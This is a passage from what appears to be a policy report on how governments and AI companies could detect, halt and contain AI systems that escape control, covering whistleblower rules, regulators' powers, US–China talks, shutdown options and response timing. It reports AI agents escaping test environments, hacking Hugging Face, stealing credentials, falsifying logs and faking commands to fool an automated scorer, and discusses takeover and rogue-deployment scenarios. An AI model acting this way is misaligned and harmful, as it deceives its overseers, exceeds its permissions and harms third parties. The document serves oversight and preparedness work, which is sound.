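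These protections apply only to employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who sees agents exchanging messages might not qualify, though California's general whistleblower law still protects reports of illegal conduct. The provisions for safety employees also don't list journalists among the people an employee may tell, so they wouldn't protect the whistleblower in AI 2027, who takes a memo to the *New York Times*.

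To be protected, an employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the danger is specific and substantial. The signs of scheming are mostly ambiguous, so a careful researcher may feel less protected early on, when a warning would be most useful. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal channel for such concerns, with monthly updates to the person who used it, and must normally share the disclosures with their officers and directors every quarter. Quarterly reporting is slow if a company trains several generations of models in a year.

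New York's law has no equivalent protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026). The EU code treats a ban on retaliation as one sign of a healthy attitude to risk. The ban protects anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks, provided they have reasonable grounds to believe the information.

### Government testing before release

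Governments could rely less on reports if their own experts examined models early. The US has a federal body for this, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which the Biden administration set up under another name in 2023. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, says CAISI evaluates some of the big companies' models. Companies submit their models voluntarily, and no general federal law makes them wait for the results before release.

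Voluntary testing can still reveal a lot. AISI, which also works with companies by agreement, saw Claude Mythos 5 misbehave in a test that AISI ran itself. But testing before release would not have prevented the July incident, which mainly involved a model OpenAI never meant to release. It would also come too late for a model like Agent-3, which helps train its successor before any release.

The Institute for Progress recommends giving CAISI at least $84 million a year and the authority to advise senior officials directly. That authority may be more useful than the money, because CAISI cannot block a release itself. If the testers find signs of scheming, somebody has to tell an official who can act.

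### What the European Commission can order

The European Commission has the clearest powers of any Western authority. Its enforcement powers over general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. They include requests for information, access to models and recalls, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can also evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine their providers, according to The Next Web's August article *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%*.

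With these powers, the Commission could demand records of an incident from a company that sells in Europe, have experts examine the model, and keep it off the European market until the company reduced the risk. But recalling a model from customers does not stop its developer from using it internally. The Commission also has no express power to order an end to a training run, least of all one in California, though the threat of losing the European market might persuade a company to stop anyway.

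The Commission may soon test the limits of its powers. According to Reuters, Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as early as that month, after both companies disclosed that their agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission had reportedly asked both companies by October how they contain and test their models.

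*EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that some lawyers argue the AI Act doesn't cover this kind of testing. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before it goes on the market. The argument is strong for the research model behind most of the July agents, which was never for sale, but much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using.

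Companies that sign the code of practice promise to report serious incidents throughout a model's life, which suggests that the exemption does not cover internal testing. But the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law. If the exemption does cover internal testing, the Commission's authority over the most capable models will be weakest during the months when developers could most easily correct them.

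### Whether anyone in the United States can stop a training run

No American authority has express power to order a company to stop training a model because it appears misaligned. The US has no comprehensive federal AI law. California's SB 53 allows fines, which only the state attorney general can seek, but has no provision for halting development. New York's law lets its regulator write rules and impose fines.

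Officials can demand information after an incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of the OpenAI hack, and state attorneys general can generally subpoena documents and witnesses in such cases. Individual members of Congress also asked OpenAI for records, with little success. A company can legally ignore a member's letter but not a committee's subpoena.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) went further and subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. It confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026), and later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios. The agency is using its ordinary power over unfair or deceptive business practices. If it found a violation, it could ask a court to order an end to the practice. To stop a training run this way,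 it would have to persuade a judge that training a model nobody can yet buy is likely to cause consumers substantial injury. That might be possible after a serious escape, but it would be very hard if the only evidence were a few suspicious probes.

Such inquiries are also slow compared with the events they concern. The FTC's subpoenas became public three months after the Hugging Face attack, and by then OpenAI had paused and restarted training twice. Inquiries can establish what a company knew and deter it from lying, but they are a poor way to intervene during an emergency.

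The Defense Production Act offers a faster route. It lets the president put national-defence orders ahead of a company's other work and allocate materials, services and facilities. It also lets the government require information from industry, a power President Biden used in an October 2023 order to make developers report large training runs and their safety tests. President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. A president could issue a similar one if the relevant parts of the Act were in force, but Congress has to renew most of them periodically.

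Using the Act to stop a run would be legally riskier. The president could try to redirect the computers to other work, much as the president in AI 2027 does with the computing power of OpenBrain's competitors. The government's lawyers would have to argue that the order allocated facilities for national defence rather than banned research, and no court has settled whether that argument holds. The company might comply while it challenged the order, and in an emergency a few weeks of compliance might be enough.

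Other emergency powers fit less well. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act deals with threats that come largely from abroad, so it suits blocking a foreign deal better than stopping a domestic training run. A president might get further by calling the chief executive, since the leading companies depend on the government for contracts, export permissions and goodwill. But a company that believed its model was safe could refuse, and officials would then have to settle on a legal argument for compelling it during a crisis.

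The federal government could also weaken the few duties that exist. In December 2025, Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they consider too burdensome, and the law firm DWT names California's and New York's laws as likely targets. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) notes that pre-empting such laws would generally take an act of Congress, so the order can lead to lawsuits against the state laws but cannot repeal them.

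### China's emergency-response framework

China has done more than the US to include AI in its general disaster planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area that needs monitoring and prevention. China's Emergency Response Law divides emergency work into four phases: prevention and preparation, monitoring for early signs of trouble, response and rescue, and rebuilding.

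In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, applied these phases to generative AI. Its guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity. They recommend automated monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs, and say providers should prepare before an emergency and assess their own response afterwards.

The guidelines are not binding, and most of China's binding rules have a different purpose. Providers of public AI services that could influence opinion must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. The assessment mainly covers political content, discrimination and reliability. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the rules for preventing a catastrophe during research and development are still underdeveloped. They recommend that China require developers to test for catastrophic risks and commit in advance to safety measures for each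 level of dangerous ability.

An existing voluntary framework from the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI calls for developers to add protection and oversight when a model approaches a "yellow line". Crossing a "red line" can lead to limits on further development or release. The lines cover loss of control as well as hacking and biological weapons.

Officials in Beijing could probably stop a Chinese company's training run faster than Washington could stop an American one, because China's emergency system exists to mobilise resources quickly and companies there can do little to resist. But officials would first have to know that something was wrong, and the assessments required for public services do not cover models used only internally. The Chinese government could therefore know as little about such a model as the American government did in July.

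### What the United States and China have agreed

A government that orders a pause will worry that its rival won't. In September 2026 the US announced a dialogue with China about AI and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The channel could be useful if a model escaped from one country onto computers in the other, because each government might otherwise mistake the model's activity for an attack by the other. But officials can only report incidents they know about. Until 20 July, even OpenAI didn't know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, so the US government could not have reported the attack.

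Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but did not specify them. China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, but Voice of America found no such agreement in the written statements after the talks.

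None of this commits either country to slow down, inspect a laboratory or warn the other about a misaligned model, but the talks give officials a place to negotiate such commitments. The Institute for Progress suggests that the US use the dialogue to draft shared guidelines for rapid gains in AI ability and to prepare ways of checking compliance.

### The pacing letter and AI 2040

*Pacing the Frontier*, the statement by AI company employees, asks the US government to support work on such tools. It appeared on 28 July, a week after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed its message. The signatories want the means to slow automated AI research deliberately, but do not say when anyone should use them.

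The Institute for Progress says the letter depends on three claims: companies are close to automating AI research, this would be dangerous, and an option to "pace" it would help. It considers the first reasonably well supported and the other two plausible but hard to measure. It also objects that "pacing" could mean almost any policy.

In its own, conditional version, the government would specify which kinds of automated research are likely to cause severe harm and set a threshold for each. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move staff and computing power to safety research or to new uses of existing models. Progress might still be much faster than it is today. People who disagree about how fast AI will improve could accept such a rule now, since it would impose little burden if the thresholds were never reached. But the government can't yet measure whether a company has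 crossed a threshold unless the company helps.

AI 2040, by the group behind AI 2027, calls for far more. Under its proposed deal among the major powers, the US and China would agree to a verified slowdown, and several companies in several countries would move gradually towards superintelligence. Kokotajlo told Axios that companies would be open about "everything but the model weights" so that outsiders could check their work. The group knows that neither government is likely to adopt the plan soon, but thinks it is worth saying what would be best even if nobody listens.

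### Could either side check?

The usual objection to such a deal is that China or the US would cheat. Devices that monitor chips without revealing a company's secrets are not yet reliable, and a determined government could extract their keys or disguise one kind of computation as another. On this view, an agreement has to wait for years of research.

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, reply that inspectors could verify a slowdown now. Each country would place inspectors in the other's AI companies, with access to the buildings and permission to read internal messages, code, work logs and records of computer use. They could question employees and look for large training runs or forbidden research. To find hidden projects, both governments would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips they could account for,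 then check satellite images and electricity use. American and Russian inspectors used similarly direct checks to count each other's nuclear warheads.

This answers the claim that verification is technically impossible, at least for large projects. Verification would still be harder than counting warheads. The outside investigators of the July incident had to leave most of their reading to AI agents, which made mistakes. Inspectors examining a whole company would depend on AI even more, and they would need to be sure that those models weren't helping to hide something.

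Counting chips would also become less effective over time. Suppose that inspectors miss 1% of a country's AI chips, and that better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability to a third every year. After four years, the hidden chips could do what 81% of the country's chips could have done at the start:

1% × 3⁴ = 81%

Inspectors could slow the development of better methods by limiting research on them in the laboratories they can see. So inspection might support a pause of a year or two quite well, but a delay until 2040 would need much better records of the world's chips.

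### Who would lose from a slowdown?

Many American officials fear that slowing down would give away the country's lead. A joint slowdown partly addresses this fear because China would have to slow down too. Choussat and Khoja add that inspectors would reveal less than people suppose, since companies already leak their methods through departing staff, publications and espionage. They suggest that if either country refused inspection, the other could slow it down with export controls, sabotage of key suppliers or cyberattacks on training runs. This is not very reassuring, because they also warn that retaliatory sabotage could grow into a wider conflict.

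The Institute for Progress would first protect the US lead in AI through tighter controls on chips and the machines that make them. It argues that a longer lead would give the US more time and leverage to manage the risks. That would help only if the US were willing to give up some of its lead to make its models safer, but in the AI 2027 scenario, the two-month lead became the main argument against stopping.

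Others worry that a government with the power to approve or forbid AI research might abuse it, or write rules that only the largest companies could meet. Critics quoted by ABC News suspect that Anthropic and OpenAI are already trying to set the terms of their own regulation as they prepare to sell shares to the public. This is a good reason not to let the companies write the rules, though their motives don't affect whether the danger is real.

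Leaving the companies alone could concentrate power too. If one of them automated its research and kept the results for internal use, its models might become far more capable than anything available to the public or the government. AI 2040 tries to avoid both outcomes by spreading development across companies and countries and making their methods public. But anyone outside the agreement could copy those methods, so publishing them would be safe only if inspectors had found nearly all the chips.

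## What remains after a system has left its developer's control

A company can halt jobs on its own computers, and a regulator can keep a model off the market. Neither measure is enough once the model is running on machines its developer doesn't control. Responders then have to find every copy, cut it off from the systems it uses and remove it. They will often need help from companies and governments that have no reason yet to believe them.

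### Recognising an escape

The clearest sign of an escape is that the suspicious activity continues after the developer has stopped the model everywhere it knows of. But a developer will try a shutdown only if it suspects its own model. The first people to notice the activity will probably be victims, and it will look to them like an ordinary break-in.

Responders have to establish which model is involved, where it is running and whether a person is directing it. Either a human hacker or an AI agent could use stolen passwords and rented servers, and the agent may be working for whoever stole it. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that in July 2026 Hugging Face detected the intrusion and began containing it before learning that OpenAI was responsible. The agents were running on OpenAI's own computers and leaving records there, which an escaped copy would not do, yet OpenAI did not make the connection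 until nine days after they first took data.

Investigators also have to convince other people. Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, cites COVID-19, where missing evidence about the disease's origin led to rival accounts and conspiracy theories. It suggests that countries investigate and name the cause of a crisis together, as Britain and the EU did when they blamed Russia for a cyber threat in December 2024.

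Responders can take some steps before they know who or what is responsible, as Hugging Face did. Attribution matters much more for drastic measures and for anything another country might mistake for an attack.

### Levels of warning

*AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, proposes a common warning scale for officials, based on a method intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. It lists seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, taking resources without permission, pursuing goals that worked in training but cause harm elsewhere, and gradual drift away from the intended behaviour. Researchers or users have already seen some form of each. The warning level depends on where the indicators appear, how often, and whether people can still correct the system.

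| Level | What moves a case to this level |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing: nobody has observed an indicator |
| 1 | An indicator appears, but only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents occur in real use, or several research findings point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Several incidents in real use show a consistent pattern across different settings |
| 4 | Incidents are widespread, three or more indicators coincide in one case, and there is strategic concealment and measurable harm |
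| 5 | Controls fail, corrections don't work, and large-scale harm continues with few ways to contain it |

The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1. But the agents falsified logs, took other people's credentials and coordinated in ways that bypassed human control, which the institute counts as a form of manipulation. The case therefore combines three indicators with concealment and real harm, which fits most of the description of Level 4. However, the incident was not widespread, and the scale doesn't make clear whether a case must meet every condition.

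The institute expects loss of control to emerge gradually, and its scale suits that pattern. But a very capable scheming AI could go from Level 1 to Level 5 and skip the levels in between, since it would have good reason to avoid small incidents. The scale is therefore more useful for tracking the whole field than for deciding what to do about one model at a given moment.

### A taxonomy of incidents

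*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) focuses on what responders should do. It uses the definition from the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which counts an event as loss of control only if AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it would be "extremely costly" or "impossible". Governments need a response plan for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly, but no response plan will help where it would be impossible. The only useful work for those cases is done beforehand, by removing whatever would make recovery impossible.

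Gruetzemacher divides the recoverable cases by cause. In an adversarial case, an AI system deliberately undermines human control. In an accidental case, no person or AI system intends the loss of control. Many agents may interact too quickly for people to intervene, or a society may come to depend on AI so heavily that it can't switch it off.

Accidental cases call for circuit-breakers, which cut connections automatically and allow a quick restart. Stock exchanges halt trading this way when prices fall too fast, and nuclear reactors shut down when readings leave the safe range. Adversarial cases call for escalation, with officials authorising each step, from isolating one system to shutting down infrastructure, and keeping it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone.

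Gruetzemacher also sorts the measures by severity. Class 0 measures are confined to a single data centre. Class 1 measures restrict important infrastructure, for example by cutting networks or whole regions of cloud computing. Class 2 measures shut down power or production on a large scale. They could disrupt food, water and medical care for billions of people, so he would reserve them for an imminent loss of human power over the future.

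Containment comes before neutralisation in every class of incident. Containment stops the system from operating freely, and neutralisation removes it. If officials restore the networks while copies survive, the system can operate freely again. After an accident, neutralisation may only require switching off the mechanism through which agents coordinated, but after an adversarial incident, people might have to check or replace equipment on an enormous scale.

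### Could anyone use these categories during an event?

Responders can't tell whether regaining control is extremely difficult or impossible until they try. An official who wrongly decided it was impossible might give up while people could still stop the system. The distinction helps planners decide what to strengthen, but in an emergency everyone should assume that recovery is possible.

The division between accidental and adversarial cases is more useful, but the July attack fits both. The agents deliberately bypassed controls, as an adversary would. But they were trying to get a better test score, and the attack grew out of messages among about 1,200 agents, which looks like the unplanned coordination that Gruetzemacher classes as accidental. He acknowledges that he offers no way to tell the two apart while an incident is still being detected.

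A response that only interrupts a system can fail. OpenAI's quick repair and restart in early July took the agents offline, but they soon got back online because nobody had dealt with what they were trying to do.

When responders are unsure, they should usually treat a local incident as adversarial. Suppose an immediate restart loses one day of work, a restart after a full check loses ten, and letting an adversary back in does as much harm as losing 200. The full check is then the better choice if the chance of an adversary is above 4.5%. Keeping a national network down for ten days would do far more harm, so officials would need much stronger evidence to justify it.

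Gruetzemacher suggests moving to a more severe class of measures when the incident has done about as much damage as the measures would do. This is a sensible rule for harm that grows slowly. For a system that is spreading, officials should compare the damage from the measures with the harm they expect, not the harm so far. If the number of affected machines doubled every day, an outbreak on 1,000 machines would reach about a million in ten days, and measures that would have been excessive at the start would then be too weak.

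### What responders could cut off

Powerful AI systems run across many computers, so there is "no single plug to pull", according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026). Responders would have to combine several measures.

| Measure | Likely reach | Collateral harm | Whose help it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting access and credentials | Accounts and services that responders know about | Small: some legitimate users lose access | The developer, the victims and cloud companies |
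| Isolating or powering down data centres | Copies at known sites | Outages for other users of the site | The owners or a court, and foreign governments for sites abroad |
| Cutting national or regional networks | Contact between copies on either side of the cut | Disruption to payments, hospitals and transport | Network companies, and neighbouring states for shared links |
| Shutting down the global internet | Slower spread and coordination, probably not a complete stop | Severe economic and human harm | Most large network operators, many of them abroad |
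| Electromagnetic pulse | Very uncertain | Ruined power grids and a risk of nuclear war | No consent to launch, but restraint from every nuclear power |
| AI tools that hunt the rogue system | Unknown | The tools could also get out of control | Owners of the machines they enter, in many countries |

Cutting the system's access is the obvious first step. The developer stops serving the model, cloud companies close the accounts it uses, and victims replace stolen credentials. Hugging Face ended the July attack this way. Cutting access is quick and easily reversed, but it doesn't affect copies that nobody has found.

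*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) concludes that neither federal nor state officials in the US could lawfully and swiftly cut the power to an escaped AI. Officials might not know where it was running. Backup generators or batteries could also keep it going, as on-site power did at data centres that lost their grid connection in two recent events. If the companies involved wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts.

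Colgan and colleagues think a power shutdown would be most useful against a moderately dangerous system on identifiable hardware. In that case, a willing owner could also leave the machines on and disconnect the building from outside networks. This stops the system from acting elsewhere and lets investigators examine it, though they must be sure they have found every connection.

### The extreme options

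*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND report, examines what the US could do against a rogue AI that had spread around the world and threatened the survival of the government or of large numbers of people. It covers only measures that the US might in principle carry out alone and at short notice. Vermeer is pessimistic about these measures, but he doesn't assess local ones such as cutting power to a data centre.

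A global internet shutdown is difficult because no single organisation runs the internet. Officials could try to make the largest network companies stop directing traffic, but most of those companies are probably outside the US. Officials could also try to shut down the central servers of the system that translates website names into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run these servers, nine based in the US and the others in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. Even after a shutdown, most lookups would keep working for about a day because other computers keep copies of the records.

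Physically disconnecting the internet would be harder still. It has more than 1,000 exchange points, where networks meet, and over 600 active or planned undersea cables. Vermeer judges that cutting the busiest of these would disrupt most traffic without ending it. All these methods would slow a rogue AI at best, and people would then have to organise its removal without the internet.

An electromagnetic pulse would come from nuclear weapons exploded in space. The pulse can damage electronics on the ground, but walls weaken it, and large data centres may be among the better-protected buildings. Nobody can settle how well it would work without trying it. If each weapon strongly affected 100,000 square kilometres, covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 of them:

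(10% × 150 million km²) / 100,000 km² = 150

Using a nuclear electromagnetic pulse against the AI would look like a first strike to other nuclear powers, which might retaliate. The pulse would also wreck the power and communications that people needed to keep fighting the AI. Vermeer doubts that this could ever be a viable option, probably rightly.

Gruetzemacher also considers specialised AI programs that would either compete with the rogue AI for computing power or search for it and delete it. He thinks they would be more useful for removing a system that people have already contained. No such programs exist yet, and one capable enough to defeat a rogue AI might need about as much freedom as the rogue AI had.

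Vermeer concludes that existing technical tools probably wouldn't work reliably, that countries need to plan together before a crisis, and that preventing one matters most.

### RAND's exercise with officials

Another RAND team tested how people might decide under these conditions. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a two-hour exercise, held over two months starting in spring 2025. Participants played the senior members of the US National Security Council advising the president. Of the 50 participants, 17 were current or former government officials and 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. One session was made up entirely of officials, while another included only one.

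In the first half, a cyberattack on driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems kills 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knows who is responsible. The second half is set a week later, when the participants learn that uncontrolled AI agents carried out the attack. The agents are spreading worldwide and taking over factories, and they don't communicate.

The participants' advice depended on whom they blamed. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to get ahead of Chinese moves elsewhere, such as in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted China's help immediately to lock down networks. The US could hardly mobilise against China while asking for its close cooperation, so blaming the wrong party in the first week could have ruined the response a week later.

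Participants found some steps that made sense whoever was responsible. They would strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolate data centres that might be compromised, and plan how to disable dangerous robots and vehicles. Once they knew about the AI agents, every group wanted to counterattack, but none knew how best to do it. Their ideas ranged from isolating a data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons.

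They lacked a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, and thought the government might have to rely on AI companies for this. They also wanted targeted shutdowns, backups for essential services, communications that a rogue AI could not have compromised, and a private channel to Beijing. In two runs they discussed what to tell the public and could not agree on whether to encourage civilians to destroy suspect machines.

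Smith and colleagues used the exercise to find problems and don't present it as a prediction. It made the participants' task easier in one respect, by giving them a confirmed answer after a week, whereas OpenAI needed longer than that to recognise its own agents.

### Which gaps have closed since 2025

Wasil, Smith and colleagues (2024) had already urged the US government to prepare for AI emergencies and made loss of control one of their three scenarios. A third RAND study, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, July 2025), found governments still unprepared, with no common framework for analysing the risk and no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. It also warned that containment might fail if a system gained significant resources before anyone noticed.

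There are now many definitions of loss of control but still no agreed one. Apollo Research found that some include failures already happening in today's systems, while others cover only highly advanced or even superintelligent AI. It then set definitions aside and drew 12 concrete scenarios from a review of 130 works. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) proposes three degrees of loss of control, based on how severe and persistent it is: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control.

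The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill in the US Congress, defines loss of control differently. According to *AI 'kill switch' bill floated by US House lawmakers* (Rozen, 2026), its definition covers a model that carries out a risky action its developer didn't intend. The Hugging Face attack would clearly meet this definition, but it would not meet the International AI Safety Report's, because OpenAI regained control within hours of deciding to. Officials using different definitions could spend the first day of a crisis disagreeing about whether control had been lost.

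In July 2026, two members of the House, one from each party, introduced a bill that would fill the gap in authority by letting the Department of Homeland Security order companies to shut down models that endanger life or the economy. According to Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (2026), developers of the most powerful systems would also have to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or stop them. The bill is still only a proposal. Colgan and colleagues object that current proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how anyone would do it.

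Some practical gaps have narrowed. Somani and colleagues asked governments to consider mandatory incident reports, and California and the EU now require them, though California's rules did not cover the July attack. The US and China have announced a channel for AI incidents, as the players in RAND's exercise had wanted. OpenAI can stop its own research jobs centrally, but that system could not stop a copy of a model running elsewhere. Curi (2026) found in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* that AI companies are planning for the aftermath of a disaster, with a focus on how the public and politicians would react.

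Governments still have no agreed threshold for an emergency. Chatham House recommends defining in advance the conditions that activate emergency powers, and keeping those powers under judicial limits. It also recommends that countries draft agreements before they need them. Diplomats had a complete text for phasing down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases, years before governments were ready to adopt it in 2016. Governments could reasonably prepare a short agreement in advance on who may disconnect what and whom to telephone first.

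### Is it worth preparing?

Gruetzemacher argues that people don't need to outwit a superintelligence if they have controls based on physical and mathematical limits that no intelligence can get round. For example, robots could stop working unless they regularly received authorisation from people, and power plants could have shutdown controls that only work by hand. He would also make shutdowns less harmful by protecting food, medicine and backup power, since leaders are more likely to order a shutdown that the population can survive. He thinks this could even deter an AI from trying to seize control.

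Others think that only the earlier decisions matter, because a system far more capable than people would have countered any emergency plan before revealing itself. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, an online essay, questions the optimism of some RAND work on this point but acknowledges how valuable success would be. A society that could stop a hostile superintelligence would also be safe from one that obeyed a rogue state or a company trying to take over.

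Which side is right depends on the system. Better emergency planning would clearly have helped against agents like those of July 2026, but it would probably have achieved nothing against Agent-5 in AI 2027, which had the government's trust and far greater abilities than its overseers. Preparation is most valuable between these two cases, when a capable model has just escaped and still depends on a few computers that people can identify. That period might last only days, so responders would need working contacts at cloud companies, a tested way to disconnect a data centre and clear authority to use it. These preparations cost much less than the extreme options, and they would also help against human hackers.

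An emergency plan for escaped models would not have stopped Agent-4, which stayed on OpenBrain's computers. Emergency plans should therefore also cover models that are still in their developer's data centres, and specify what evidence would be enough to disconnect them.

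## Whether the options would be used in time

Shutdown systems, review gates and legal powers help only if somebody uses them before they stop working. This gives a simple condition for every decision point:

time to notice + time to decide + time to act < time until the option closes

In July 2026 OpenAI could have stopped its agents before they took anything from Hugging Face. The agents got back onto the internet early on 8 July and extracted the first data about 77 hours later. The decisive alert did not come until 11 days after they got back online, when they had already taken data.

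According to OpenAI, an agent left the first note on the improvised message board on 12 May. A team saw such messages on about 26 May, which left more than six weeks to decide and act before the break-in. OpenAI stopped the research model on 25 July, about 60 days after that. Better monitoring would have shortened the delay in July, but not this longer one, because the team had already seen the messages.

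### The same delays with faster research

OpenAI's models did not become much more capable during those weeks. In AI 2027, Agent-4 speeds up research on better algorithms 50-fold, so a delay of 11 days would bring about a year and a half of the progress that people could make without AI:

11 days × 50 = 550 days ≈ 1.5 years

The table applies the same calculation to three delays from 2026. The 1.7-fold speed-up is the forecasters' November estimate for one leading company. In the scenario, Agent-3 reaches the 10-fold speed-up in June.

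| Delay in 2026 | Progress at 1.7-fold | At 10-fold | At 50-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 days, from internet access to the decisive alert in July | 19 days | 3.6 months | 1.5 years |
| 60 days, from the first observation to stopping the model | 15 weeks | 1.6 years | 8.2 years |
| 2.5 hours, from alert to stop in September | 4 hours | 1 day | 5 days |

The scenario assumes the factor of 50, and nobody has observed anything close to it. The factor also leaves out growth in computing power. Better algorithms do not remove an option by themselves. For example, a shutdown order stops working when the model can prevent it or has copied itself elsewhere, and a year of progress may or may not make the model capable of either.

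A faster model might also do damage sooner. On 20 September an agent escaped through a loophole in DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, according to Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026). OpenAI stopped it after about two and three quarter hours, far less than the 77 hours that the July agents had needed. If those agents had worked 50 times as fast, they would have needed about an hour and a half. OpenAI would still have stopped them in time if it had met its targets of half an hour to raise an alert and another half hour to pause, but a response as slow as September's would have been too late.

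### Why people might decide too late

Ambiguous evidence favours the side without the burden of proof. Musheno, in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, writes that studies have not shown any released frontier model to have a lasting objective incompatible with human safety or control. In staged tests, however, models have concealed their abilities, weakened oversight and resisted correction. This evidence is not enough for a researcher to prove that a model is dangerous or for a manager to prove that it is safe. In AI 2027, the burden of proof falls on the worried researchers, who lose a 6–4 vote in one ending.

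A company can shift the burden of proof in advance, as OpenAI did when it told staff to pause after a severe alarm unless they could show it was false. But that rule covers a single alarm over half an hour, and doesn't settle what to do with a valuable model that has looked slightly suspicious for three months.

Competition leaves less time to notice a problem, as well as less time to decide what to do about it. Chris Canal, who runs an independent testing company, told Axios that testers used to get about five weeks with a model before its launch and now sometimes get as little as five days. An agreement between rivals would ease the pressure. *Coordinated Pausing* discusses how developers could all pause when one discovers a sufficiently dangerous model, and ABC News reports that OpenAI representatives said they had discussed pausing development with Anthropic and Google. Still, companies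 paused four times in 2026 without a public agreement of this kind, so competition seems to shorten pauses more than it prevents them.

People also get used to small failures. *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace* quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who told *TIME* that related incidents had been happening internally "for a while" and that the company always tried to patch them. In *Unreleased OpenAI Models Autonomously Hack HuggingFace*, Linch warns that people will rationalise each new failure unless clear red lines are set in advance. No team can treat every episode as an emergency when there are tens of thousands of them. OpenAI and Anthropic were examining that many by late September, according to an Axios report quoted by the technology blogger Michael Parekh.

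The best evidence against this worry is that OpenAI became much less tolerant of the same kind of failure. In May, staff saw agents using the internet without permission, and training continued. In September, one agent got online, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days. But the pause came only two months after a public embarrassment, and such caution may fade.

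An official scale can make serious incidents look routine too. In August, the Institute for Security and Technology (IST) put three recent incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models at Level 2 on its 0-to-5 warning scale (*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, 2026). It did so before outside investigators reported that the agents had falsified their logs. One of the scale's designers explains in IST's *Q&A* (2026) that a case moves from Level 3 to Level 4 when people may no longer be able to reverse it. A government that waited for Level 4 before acting would therefore have already begun to lose options.

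Leaders are slower to withdraw a model they rely on, and the obvious precaution is to keep an older model ready. The events of 2026 provide little evidence about whether this would be enough, because the pauses mostly affected models still in training, which left the companies with most of the AI help they already had.

When secrecy confines information to a few leaders, they can decide faster than a legislature, but they also share an interest in continuing, and nobody outside can correct them. Platformer points out that OpenAI didn't have to publish so much detail about the July attack. Secrets do get out through victims and employees, and in September the Anthropic engineer Jacob Coxon resigned in a public post calling for a pause. But these disclosures come at unpredictable times, and a resignation seldom gives outsiders the evidence they need.

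METR has called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. Such an investigation would take too long to stop an attack in progress, but it could keep a company from restarting with the same fault, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

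The model might also delay the decision by interfering with the evidence. Cotra (2026), one of three outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, reports in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that in about 7% of the transcripts, an agent pretended to run one command while running another. The deception was aimed at an automated scorer, but it also altered records that people would read.

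Cotra expects frontier agents to be able to maintain a hidden rogue deployment inside an AI company within about six months, or by early 2027. Such agents could recruit newer models and weaken the systems meant to find them while the company handed more of its work to AI. But the false commands she saw were mostly small, fairly obvious tests, and the agents were not trying hard to hide from people. Her forecast depends on both ability and motive growing quickly, which is a serious possibility, though one incident can't show how fast either is growing.

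### Would catching an escape attempt be enough?

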